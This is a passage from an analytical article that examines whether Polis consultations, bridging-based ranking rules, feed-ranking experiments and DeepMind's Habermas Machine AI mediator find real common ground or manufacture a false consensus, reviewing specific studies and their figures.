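| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The two methods gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 consultations. The recalculation found more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate, and choosing the right number of groups is hard for any clustering method.

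Organisers, journalists and researchers often lead with the number of groups, as if it showed how many camps a public contains. In more than a third of these consultations, an equally defensible calculation would have given a different number. Regrouping the same voters can also change whether "all groups agree", as it did with the council's road. The total votes on each statement do not depend on the grouping, so it is much safer to report that "240 of the 300 people who voted on this agreed".

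### Bowling Green's 2,370 ideas

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, whose largest city is Bowling Green, used Polis to ask people what they wanted to see in the area over the next 25 years. The county's partners included Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator. Apolitical reports that the consultation ran from 14 February to 17 March and was open to anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county. Afterwards, Jigsaw's Sensemaker tool, which uses Google's Gemini models, sorted the ideas by topic and measured agreement.

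*We Asked. You answered* (2025), the public report by the local firm Innovation Engine, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* puts the number of ideas at 3,940. According to Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* (2025), 2,370 of them, or 60%, reached 80% agreement.

This turnout was impressive, given that Warren County's chief executive, Doug Gorman, said a town hall meeting on these topics would draw 23 people. Tech Brew (2025) describes outreach in nine languages, with advertising at international supermarkets and visits to refugee communities. But Gizmodo's figure of about 10% of residents is too high, because it compares participants from the whole county with the population of the city. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* (2025) gives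 a population of 150,000 for the area, which would make the turnout about 5%. Polis also usually identifies participants by a browser cookie, so someone who voted on both a phone and a laptop may count twice.

The organisers presented agreement as the main finding. Sam Ford of Innovation Engine told StateScoop that "a high proportion of these statements had 80% or more agreement". The public report told residents that "we did agree on a lot". Gizmodo went further and wrote that the town's residents "agree on almost everything".

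Gizmodo also wrote that at least 80% of "the respondents" could agree on the 2,370 ideas. But each respondent voted on only some of the ideas. A million votes over 3,940 ideas is about 263 votes per idea, or one participant in thirty. A random sample of 263 people would be large enough for a fair estimate, but the software did not choose voters for each idea at random. For at least the first two weeks, before the coding error of March 2025, the standard version of Polis would have steered people towards ideas that others had already liked.

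The 80% threshold was also not a bridging score, because it counted all voters together.

The count of 2,370 is harder to interpret than any single approval rate, because it depends on which ideas people submitted. Suppose 60 of 100 ideas pass the threshold, and ten more people then each propose a new restaurant in slightly different words. If all ten proposals pass, the share rises from 60% to 64% although nobody has changed their mind. Small and colleagues warn that such duplicates become more common as a consultation grows. In Bowling Green, residents submitted 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities, compared with 32 about integrating immigrants and refugees. A different mix of ideas could have produced a different headline from the same residents.

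The question invited wishes, so people could support a new museum, wider roads and more parkland without deciding which to pay for first. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is not well suited to ranking priorities. The result is useful as a guide to individual projects, but it does not show that the county has few political divisions. For example, Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that more than 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, a specific claim that a planner can check and use.

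The Bowling Green consultation inspired a national project called "We the People", in which AI models condensed answers from more than 2,400 Americans into 27 statements. Power 107's *AI polling* reports that most of these had over 80% agreement, and that the pollster Scott Rasmussen concluded that the United States is "a 10-10-80 nation", with 80% of people between two extremes. This agreement is weak evidence for his conclusion, because the statements were drafted to sum up what participants had said.

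### The case for Polis

Many of these faults lie in how people describe Polis results, and readers can correct them using the platform, which shows the statements that divide groups as well as those that unite them. According to *Opinion Groups*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, one purpose of the groups is to understand where people who think differently stand. Tech Brew noted that marijuana legalisation and private schools were contentious in Bowling Green's results, so readers could learn about these disputes even though the headlines left them out.

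Connor (2026), an anthropologist, makes a more basic objection in *Computing consensus*, arguing that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" because it treats agreement as a pattern for a computer to find, when people should reach it through discussion. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in a small Dutch city, told Connor that his group gave up Polis after one trial, in which the software identified consensus among seemingly unrelated statements. His complaint is fair if a convener treats the top statements as a joint position. It is weaker when Polis is used only to prepare for a meeting, as it was in Taiwan.

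Open data are the strongest part of the defence. The exported files include rejected statements and any votes on them, so outsiders can look for views that a convener removed. Gelauff's criticisms of Polis were possible only because the code and many of the votes were public.

Outsiders can also apply other rules to the same votes. *Improving Bowling Green / Warren County* does this for an earlier Polis consultation in the city, held in 2018. The site lets readers compare the statements that different voting methods select, including some that favour popular statements and some that aim to represent as many people as possible. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial by Naveen Venkat in which people felt better represented by a summary based on one such method than by the summary from Polis.

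Re-analysis is limited because the files do not record when moderators acted or which statements each participant saw and skipped. Bowling Green also stored no demographic data, which protected residents' privacy but means outsiders cannot check whether the 7,890 participants resembled the rest of the county.

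## What do tests of bridging-based ranking show?

Researchers have tested bridging-based ranking on recorded votes and in live social media feeds. With recorded votes, they choose a few statements by different rules and count the participants who approve of none of them. On average, bridging leaves out fewer people than choosing by total approval, but more than rules designed for representation. In live feeds, researchers change which posts people see and then ask those people how they feel about the other side. The one large field experiment that ranked posts by predicted cross-party approval found no clear effect on hostility.

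### A guarantee for large groups

A council with hundreds of statements about its road may have room to publish only four. If it picks the four with the highest scores, the same people may have approved all of them. Justified representation, a fairness condition on the whole selection, requires that at least one member of every large enough like-minded group approves at least one of the selected statements.

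A group is large enough if it makes up a proportional share of the participants. With 100 people and 4 statements to choose, that share is 25. If any 25 people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve a selected statement.

Suppose 60 villagers approve every statement in favour of the road and 40 conservationists approve every statement against it. The four statements with the highest total approval all favour the road, so a selection made this way includes nothing the conservationists approve and fails the test. Replacing one of the four with a statement against the road makes the selection pass.

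The guarantee is weak. When 25 people share a favourite statement, the selection must include something that at least one of them approves, but the other 24 may approve nothing in it. The guarantee would not cover four camps of 24 people, each with a different favourite. It also would not cover the 12 householders on the route, because a group of 12 in 100 qualifies only if the council selects at least nine statements.

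Justified representation can also give a small camp too many of the selected statements. Suppose a council selects four statements to represent 75 villagers who want a road and 25 conservationists who oppose it. One statement for the road and three against it would satisfy justified representation, since everyone approves at least one of the four. Balanced justified representation rules this out by assigning each person to one selected statement, with 25 people per statement. No group of 25 people who all approve the same statement may be assigned entirely to statements they reject. A single statement for the road has room for only 25 villagers, so the other 50 would be assigned to statements they reject. The council therefore has to choose three statements for the road and one against.

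Both versions protect people from being left out, but a selection can satisfy them and still hide the dispute. If all 100 residents approve "Keep residents informed" and three similar statements, selecting those four satisfies both versions, but a reader would not learn that the village is divided over the road.

### What the guarantee costs

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) added justified representation to three ways of ranking comments. The data came from Remesh, a platform where participants answer questions in their own words and vote on a few of one another's answers. In two sessions in 2024, each with about 300 participants, Americans discussed campus protests and the right to assemble.

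The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, selected eight answers to each of ten questions. They ranked the answers separately by total approval, by max-min agreement among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, and by a text score from Google's Perspective API. The text score rates the wording for seven qualities, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and does not use votes.

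They then made a second selection for each score, with the guarantee built in:

1. Consider only the people who do not yet approve any selected answer. Find the answer that most of them approve, and select it if its supporters among them number at least an eighth of all participants.
2. Repeat until no remaining answer has that much support among them.
3. Fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring answers.

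| Ranking score | Participants with no approved answer | The same, with the guarantee | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Max-min agreement | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Text score | 5% | 2% | about 11% |

The last column compares the combined score of the eight answers with and without the guarantee. For the text score, the paper's main text gives a ratio equivalent to a 15% loss, but its figures for the ten questions average about 11%.

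Max-min agreement had a small advantage over total approval overall, but on three of the ten questions it left more people without any answer they approved of. On the question of what makes a protest appropriate, it left out 28% of participants, compared with 25% for total approval. An answer can have good support in all three political camps and still appeal to the same people within each camp as the other seven answers do.

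The guarantee lowered the score only slightly because one or two answers were always enough to satisfy it, which left at least six places for the highest scorers. Revel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose there are *k* places and participants fall into *g* camps, each with an answer that all its members approve. Choosing one such answer per camp gives every participant an answer they approve, and the other *k* − *g* places can go to the top scorers. The selection therefore keeps at least (*k* − *g*)/*k* of the best possible score, or 75% with eight places and two camps. Without such clear camps, the loss can be much larger: in the worst case for max-min agreement, a selection of ten answers keeps only a tenth of the best possible score.

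The formal guarantee, justified representation, can require very little. When asked how to restrict inappropriate protests, participants gave many popular answers about policing and punishment. The eight most popular answers satisfied the guarantee even though 12% of participants approved none of them, because with eight answers it protects only groups of at least an eighth (12.5%). The researchers' procedure replaced "More of a police presence" with "Crowd control; dialogue", and the share left out fell to 1%. But someone who wants barriers and someone who wants negotiations could both approve "Crowd control; dialogue", and both would count as represented.

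These percentages also depend on votes that Remesh's software predicted. The researchers counted any estimate above 50% as approval. They suspect the software may have favoured longer answers, which also tend to get higher text scores. That might partly explain why selections based on the text score satisfied the guarantee on all ten questions, while those based on max-min agreement did so on only five.

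### Comparing more rules

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared a wider range of rules on six of the earlier study's ten questions. The results show how the rules perform with different numbers of places, but because the questions overlap, they do not independently confirm the earlier study.

A question counted as controversial if more than 20% of participants approved none of five randomly chosen answers, and as consensual if fewer than 5% approved none. The two controversial questions were how people's own experience of protests had influenced their view of the right to assemble, and what makes a protest appropriate.

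The researchers tested total approval, max-min agreement across political groups, justified representation and its balanced version. They also tested a diversity rule, which tries to ensure that every answer left out had similar supporters and opponents to a selected one, and their own rule, which combines balance with diversity. They used random selection as a baseline. They also tried a ChatGPT model, but left it out of the main comparison because it sometimes returned fewer answers than requested.

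On the controversial questions, total approval did no better than random selection at giving people something they approved, and sometimes did worse. Max-min agreement did better than total approval but usually trailed the rules with a representation guarantee. No rule was best on every criterion:

| Criterion | Rule that usually did best |
|---|---|
| Fewest people with no approved answer, when selecting two or three | Balance combined with diversity |
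| At least one answer with high approval in every political group | Max-min agreement |
| Selected answers cover the full range of opinion | Diversity |
| Few near-duplicates among the selected answers | Diversity |

The diversity rule guarantees nothing to any group, but it sometimes left out fewer people than either version of justified representation when there were more places to fill.

Hafid and colleagues report that max-min agreement consistently improved on total approval, but Revel and colleagues found the reverse for one of these two questions when they selected eight answers. One possible reason is that Hafid and colleagues' data grouped participants into five political categories, from very liberal to very conservative, instead of three. Regrouping the same voters can change which answers win.

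Hafid and colleagues' results by political group could also hide badly served groups. They calculated the share of people in each group with no approved answer, then reported the median so that one badly served group would not dominate the result. If the shares in five groups were 2%, 3%, 4%, 40% and 50%, the median would be 4%, even though two groups were badly served. Anyone looking for a false consensus needs to find those groups. The earlier study is more informative here because Revel and colleagues looked at each of their three political groups separately. They found that adding the guarantee to total approval or max-min agreement improved representation in all three on every question.

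The near-duplicate results also need careful interpretation. Hafid and colleagues compare two answers by the share of participants who voted differently on them, with a threshold of 80%. As published, this rule counts two answers as near-duplicates even if most participants approved one and rejected the other.

The researchers' definition of balance is also stricter than the one given above. It requires one of the 25 people to be assigned to the statement they share. Four places could not meet this requirement if five statements each had 25 supporters, and the procedure the researchers ran does not enforce it.

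To check that predicted votes had not produced their findings, the researchers repeated the comparison on 174 groups of five people from the Habermas Machine study, in which everyone had voted on every opinion. The rules with a representation guarantee again did well. The public data did not include political leanings, so this check could not cover max-min agreement. Total approval did best when the researchers selected a single opinion, which surprised them, but the opinion with the most supporters always leaves the fewest people without one they approve.

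In all these tests, researchers used old votes to reselect statements and did not ask participants what they thought of the results. In Venkat's 2024 trial of Polis summaries, people did give their views and preferred an alternative, but this does not show that an outsider would learn more about the dispute from that alternative.

### Common ground among peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues worked on the hardest real dispute in this literature, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they ran a project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own dialogue on Remesh, and about 120 people then joined a shared dialogue.

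Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. A GPT-4 model picked out the distinct ideas from the answers that scored well on max-min agreement or the Community Notes method, then wrote each one up, keeping participants' own phrases where possible. Native speakers checked the wording, and Israeli and Palestinian reviewers approved it. All participants then voted on every finished statement.

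The last vote makes this stronger evidence than a ranking alone. It relied on no predicted votes, and people judged the text that the organisers intended to publish. All five demands addressed to world leaders had at least 90% agreement in each of the three groups. Five messages to residents of the region had at least 84%. These are some of the results:

| Statement | Agreement in the group that liked it least |
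|---|---|
| Recognise the right of both peoples to self-determination | 96% |
| An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages | 92% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |

Konya and colleagues warn that bridging tends to favour "anodyne or abstract statements", because agreement on them is easier to find. These results only partly fit this pattern. The demand to end settlement expansion is specific and contested, and it still passed, although with the lowest agreement of the ten. "We all must condemn violence and promote human dignity" got 93% agreement, but it commits people to much less.

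The project also clarified at least one disagreement over wording. Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed this, some worried that it would forbid any discussion of why the attack happened. They agreed that "justifying" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was allowed. A ranking algorithm could not have detected from approval votes that people were reading the word differently.

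The participants had chosen to work for peace and then chose to join this process, so their agreement is very little evidence of what Israelis or Palestinians in general think, as Konya and colleagues make clear. A peace negotiator could use the result to find demands that activists on all sides would campaign for, but not to predict how either public would vote.

The team also published selectively to avoid inflaming the conflict. It released only statements of common ground meant for the public and some earlier results that had helped the groups trust one another. It did not publish figures for each side, so readers cannot tell how many people an 84% agreement rate represents or which group was least enthusiastic. There are good reasons for this secrecy in a war, but it prevents outsiders from checking what the participants still disagreed about.

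The organisers turned the five demands into a letter that begins "We write as a united body of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders". Konya and colleagues report votes on the demands but none on the letter as a whole. "United" fairly describes the participants' support for those demands, but a politician who receives the letter might easily think they agree on much more. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether bridging found agreement that an ordinary meeting would have missed.

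### Changing what people see

Researchers have used experiments on live feeds to test whether a different ranking changes people. In the largest, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on desktop computers, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings or to the platforms' normal feeds.

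The main outcome combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. A negative number means less polarisation, in standard deviations:

| Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Promote compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | No |
| Do the same, and demote insults and outrage | −0.042 | Yes |
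| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | No |
| Replace political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | No |
| Add news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044 | Yes |
| All five rankings together | −0.027 | Yes |

The combined effect is small. It includes a fall of about 1.5 degrees, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. Part of that fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own side. Stray and colleagues compare the fall with the gap's long-term growth in the United States, which is about 0.6 degrees a year. They expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because the people who write posts would adapt and because the extension could not change feeds on phones.

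Only one of the five rankings measured bridging as approval across groups. The first two in the table have "bridging" in their names, but they score a post's wording, regardless of who agrees with it. A politely argued partisan post could therefore score well on both.

The ranking that did test cross-party approval used a language model's predictions instead of votes. GPT-4o-mini rated each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. A post needed at least 3 on both ratings, and its score was the lower of the two (max-min agreement). The researchers did not systematically check the predictions against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

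The result for this ranking was −0.011, with a margin of error of about 0.035, so the ranking could have reduced polarisation as much as the best rankings did, had no effect, or increased it slightly. The ranking also started in October, a month later than the first two, and the team changed its settings several times. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that bridging reduces hostility.

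Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hostile content in a shorter experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They followed 1,256 American users for ten days in the summer of 2024 and changed their feeds for the last seven. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers moved posts with at least four of these features down the feed for some participants and showed more of them to others.

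Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party at the end than a comparison group with an unaltered feed. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than their own comparison group. People also reported less anger and sadness while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, although this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The similar but opposite changes in warmth are good evidence that the posts affected people's feelings. But the ranking did not favour posts that both parties approved of, so the experiment did not test bridging.

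### Did anyone measure lost disagreement?

Neither experiment directly measured whether participants became less aware of real disagreement, although both made large changes to the political content they saw. Piccardi and colleagues classed about a third of the political posts in participants' ordinary feeds as hostile by their definition. In the reduced-exposure group, nearly all of those posts moved so far down the feed that participants were unlikely to see them. Participants probably lost little by missing many of these posts, but an angry post may also be how a reader learns how strongly the other side objects to a policy.

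In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the cross-party ranking replaced all the political posts in each batch it processed, regardless of their content. Some of the posts it removed may have made one party's case on abortion or immigration in terms only its supporters liked. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to enforce consensus. Their surveys asked about empathy, support for violence, well-being, trust and knowledge of the news, but not whether people still knew what the parties disagreed about.

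The news quiz comes closest to measuring false consensus. Participants had to say which of five political headlines were true, and the rankings had no significant effect on scores overall. Among Democrats, however, scores fell by 0.147 standard deviations, a much larger change than the one in polarisation. This may be a chance result, because the researchers tested many outcomes in several subgroups, but it is still a reason to check what people stop learning when a feed becomes less divisive.

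The team could do some of that with the 196 million posts and comments it recorded participants seeing. Researchers could take one issue, such as abortion, and compare the range of positions in altered and normal feeds. A future experiment could ask people what share of each party opposes a particular policy, and compare their answers with a good poll. If people with a bridging feed underestimated the opposition more than people with a normal feed, the ranking would have created a false consensus, even if it had also made them friendlier.

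## Does the Habermas Machine find common ground or create it?

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind, writes new statements, whereas a ranking rule can only choose among statements people have already written. Its statements may express an agreement that a group already had, or they may lead people to agree for the first time. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the founding experiment, which had 5,734 participants in the UK, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. Participants liked the machine's statements, and their groups were less divided at the end. These two findings need separate explanations, because people can approve of a text without changing their minds about the issue.

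### From private opinions to a group statement

The name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure. A group of up to five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person rates their agreement with a position on the question from 1 to 7 and privately writes a short opinion with reasons.
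2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements, for instance 32.
3. A second model, called the reward model, takes one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software runs an election, using the predicted rankings as ballots.
5. Participants rank a shortlist of drafts themselves, and their ballots decide the winner.
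6. Each participant writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the group votes again.
8. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one, and say once more where they stand on the original question.

One round takes about 15 minutes. Participants never talk to one another.

The elections use the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *habermas machine*, gives two reasons for using this method: adding near-copies of a draft does not change the outcome, which is useful when a language model writes many similar drafts, and the method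 is fairly resistant to insincere voting.

Unlike the bridging rules used for ranking comments, this election does not require support from both sides. Suppose three villagers and two conservationists rank three drafts about the council's road:

| Draft | Three villagers | Two conservationists |
|---|---|---|
| "Build the road" | 1st | 3rd |
| "Build a narrow road for residents and ambulances" | 2nd | 2nd |
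| "Build no road" | 3rd | 1st |

"Build the road" wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, although two of the five people like it least. The minority's protection therefore depends heavily on the drafts. If every draft contains some concession to the conservationists, whichever draft the villagers choose will include one. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the drafts diverse or representative.

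In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the reward model may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The group's own vote corrects some of these errors, but members cannot choose a draft that the simulated election has already eliminated.

When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The system therefore selects for high approval, much as an engagement-based feed selects for clicks. High approval shows that this selection worked, but an evaluator needs other evidence to show that the group really had this much in common.

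### The 2022 predecessor

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, built by many of the same researchers. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in 746 groups. This version had no critiques or ranked ballots. Its reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each of 16 drafts, and the software picked the draft with the highest average predicted agreement.

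In about half of the rounds, everyone in the group was on the same side from the start. In 40.8% of the other rounds, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. 65.6% of its statements split the group less than the original question had.

The team also tried choosing the draft with the highest minimum predicted agreement among group members (max-min agreement applied to individuals), and the draft with the highest product of everyone's predicted agreement. Neither rule reliably changed the average rating or the least satisfied member's rating. In groups this small, the choice of fairness rule seems to have mattered less than which drafts were available to choose from.

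Bakker and colleagues then tested whether their model was using people's opinions or just writing agreeable prose. For some statements, the software silently left out one or two members' opinions. Those members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than the members whose opinions it had used. Their ratings of the statement's quality were not reliably different. So the model responded to what people wrote, and participants did not endorse a statement simply because it was presented as the group's. But the gap was modest, so either much of the approval had little to do with the individual's own contribution, or other members had made similar points.

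One of the published examples shows how such a statement can lose a disagreement. Bakker and colleagues picked it at random from divisive questions with three opinions. The question was whether to lower speed limits:

| Source | Position |
|---|---|
| Person 1 | Higher limits are fine, but some lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, should come down |
| Person 2 | Limits should come down, to reduce pollution, fuel use and deaths |
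| Person 3 | Limits are mainly fine, and it is good that they are lower near schools |
| The model's statement | Limits are "currently appropriate", but need stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving too fast |

Two of the three people wanted lower limits somewhere, but the statement does not mention this. Person 2's concerns about fuel and pollution appear only as reasons for public education. All three might still have found the text acceptable. A transport minister who read only that text would conclude that nobody in the group wanted a change. A single example from an early system can't show how often this happens, but Bakker and colleagues warned that someone could present such a statement as unanimous and use it to justify unwarranted action.

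### What the 2024 statements contained

In the 2024 experiment, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The human mediators were amateurs from the same pool as the participants, and the comparison included no critique round. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional facilitator who can question people and revise a draft. Speed is a clearer advantage, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

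A preference for the machine's text is also only weak evidence that the text was more faithful. Bakker and colleagues had suggested that people may have preferred their model's statements partly because the writing was better. In 2024, outside raters found no significant difference in how well the machine's and the human statements included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues measured the minority's influence on the text more directly, using embeddings to estimate where a group statement lay between the majority's opinions and the minority's. Embeddings represent texts as long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. A minority weight of 0 would mean that the statement matched the majority's opinions alone, and a weight of 0.5 would put it halfway between the two.

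Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones, about a quarter more than their share. Critiques are a plausible reason for the increase, since people who dislike a draft usually have more to say about it than people who are content.

This measure captures the content of a text better than its conclusion. A statement about the council's road might mention rare birds, erosion and the need for wildlife surveys before ending with "and we support the road". Most of its wording would come from the conservationists, even though it sides with the villagers. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves new ideas that do not lie on a line between the original opinions.

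One of these new ideas appeared in a session on compulsory voting, which *habermas machine* describes using the experiment's supplementary materials. The winning first statement acknowledged the benefits of compulsory voting but was mainly against it. It also proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. The revised statements changed only minor details. Four of the five participants ended up opposing fines for non-voters, and the fifth, who had stopped taking part by the critique stage, still disagreed.

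In that session, the machine created part of the common ground. This doesn't necessarily make the consensus false, because human mediators also suggest compromises, and the participants could read the proposal and object to it. But it would be misleading to report that residents had come to the consultation wanting a turnout campaign.

Vague wording does not seem to explain why people endorsed the statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* examined about 70 of the machine's statements from this experiment on each of eight topics and found that ambiguous statements failed to win over opponents. To measure ambiguity, the researchers had a language model invent concrete cases and role-play people with different interests, then calculated how much these simulated people disagreed about what each statement would permit.

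The simulated readers may not interpret statements as real people do. The one comparison with human raters, on rules about speech at universities, showed a moderate correlation of 0.48. The researchers did not check their measure against people on the Habermas Machine data. Those statements were also written for groups of four or five, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

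### What happened to people's opinions

To see whether groups became less divided, the researchers compared people's positions before and after. The group agreement index is the percentage of a group on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller side. In a group of five, it takes these values if nobody is neutral:

| Split | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 60 − 40 | 20 |
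| 4 to 1 | 80 − 20 | 60 |
| 5 to 0 | 100 − 0 | 100 |

One person changing sides moves the index by 40 points. After AI mediation, the index rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups and no one else changing sides.

In one cohort, the proportion of unanimous groups increased from 22.8% to 38.6%. This may be much the same change as the rise in the average index, although it sounds much larger. If each newly unanimous group had started with a single dissenter among five people, the dissenters' conversion would raise the average index by about six points (15.8% of 40). The headline figure would then depend largely on the conversion of lone dissenters, who face the most pressure to conform.

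Overall, opinions drifted towards the side that was already larger. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Random changes of mind would not produce this drift. In a group split four to one, four people could leave the larger side and only one could join it, so careless or wavering answers should shrink majorities on average.

The statements and the opinions thus moved in opposite directions. Revised statements gave minorities more weight than their numbers would justify, while group members drifted towards the majority. Both can happen because a statement that gives weight to protecting a forest may itself persuade a conservationist to accept a road. Checking only the text would show that the minority view was well represented, but not that fewer people now held it.

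The researchers repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population demographically. On some topics, the views of separate groups shifted in the same direction, but views on Brexit did not shift. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports a talk in which Tessler described the shifts as small but significant, and said that views on deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

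The Brexit result is evidence against the fear that the machine can talk people into anything. By 2024, most British people had spent years hearing arguments about Brexit, so a 15-minute exercise could add little. The result also gives less reason to expect the system to help a country divided over questions like this one. People seem to change their views when they hold them loosely, and both good arguments and social pressure can change such views.

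### Why did opinions move?

People may have understood the issue better, conformed to a text that they believed was their group's view, or followed a bias in the model. Comparing what happened under different conditions helps to narrow this down:

| Condition | What participants read | Agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediation | A group statement by the machine | Rose |
| Human mediation | A group statement by another person | Rose by about as much |
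| No mediation | The other members' opinions | Did not change |

The unmediated groups show that reading others' opinions or answering the same question again was not enough to raise agreement. *habermas machine* reports that human mediators raised agreement about as much as the machine did, so the cause is unlikely to be a persuasive power unique to AI. Both successful conditions included a single statement written on the group's behalf.

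Such a statement could help people understand the dispute. With five separate paragraphs, each reader has to work out how the arguments fit together, and many will not bother. A good mediator does this for them and may show that two positions are compatible. Participants often reported learning about the issue and about other viewpoints. Better understanding could also explain why groups in the virtual assembly shifted in the same direction, since they may have found the same arguments convincing whichever side their own majority was on.

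But the statement could also work through conformity. It is often written in terms of "we", and a dissenter can see from it where the rest of the group probably stands. Separate opinions also show who is in the majority, but they don't give a dissenter a ready-made position to join. The drift towards the larger side fits conformity well, but it also fits persuasion, since four people will usually supply more arguments than one. The growth of minorities in at least a fifth of rounds is harder to explain by conformity alone.

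Participants wrote privately and never met, which removed some of the usual sources of pressure, since no one could frown at them or talk over them. In surveys afterwards, they said they had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint and had usually influenced the outcome. In the 2022 test with omitted opinions, members whose views the software ignored saw the same kind of group statement as everyone else but agreed with it less. However, that test measured approval of the text, and someone may reject a statement while still moving towards the majority on the issue.

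The most useful further evidence would come from showing some participants a statement labelled as their group's view and showing others the same statement labelled as a newspaper editorial. If only the first set of participants changed their opinions, the arguments in the text could not be the reason.

Tessler and colleagues tested for model bias by checking whether a slant in the group statements predicted how participants' opinions changed, and found no statistical relationship. This is reassuring, but the test could miss a small bias that would still matter in a national consultation. The group agreement index would not reveal such a bias either, because it is the same whether a group unites for or against a policy.

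A later DeepMind experiment shows that an AI mediator can influence a decision without raising agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed how to divide $7,200 in real donations between charities. Groups of three talked by text for five minutes in each of three rounds. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, groups had either no facilitator, an AI that mainly summarised, or an AI told to intervene when the discussion went wrong, for example when people agreed too early.

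Neither AI facilitator significantly increased consensus compared with having none, but facilitation changed some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. People preferred having an AI facilitator, most often because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, though the researchers found that participation was no more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI had shifted the result in a particular direction.

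Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory, so some of those shifts may be due to chance. Their experiment also differs from the Habermas Machine in ways that could explain why agreement did not rise. The facilitators joined a live conversation, whereas the Habermas Machine gives people a statement to vote on and revise. Every group also knew that greater agreement would give it more say over the final donations, so even the groups without a facilitator had a reason to converge.

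The findings on trust are more directly relevant. If people can feel included when participation has not become more equal, and can trust a process that is steering them, then participants' reports of feeling no pressure in the 2024 experiment can't rule out influence they didn't notice. The 2024 evidence against model bias rests mainly on the statistical check and the comparison with human mediators.

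### Little dialogue, and no later check

James Fishkin, the political scientist who pioneered deliberative polling, complains that the Habermas Machine contains little dialogue. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answers a set of questions, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, and then answers the questions again. With the Habermas Machine, participants exchange text only with the AI mediator, so they cannot ask one another what they meant, or answer an objection and hear the reply.

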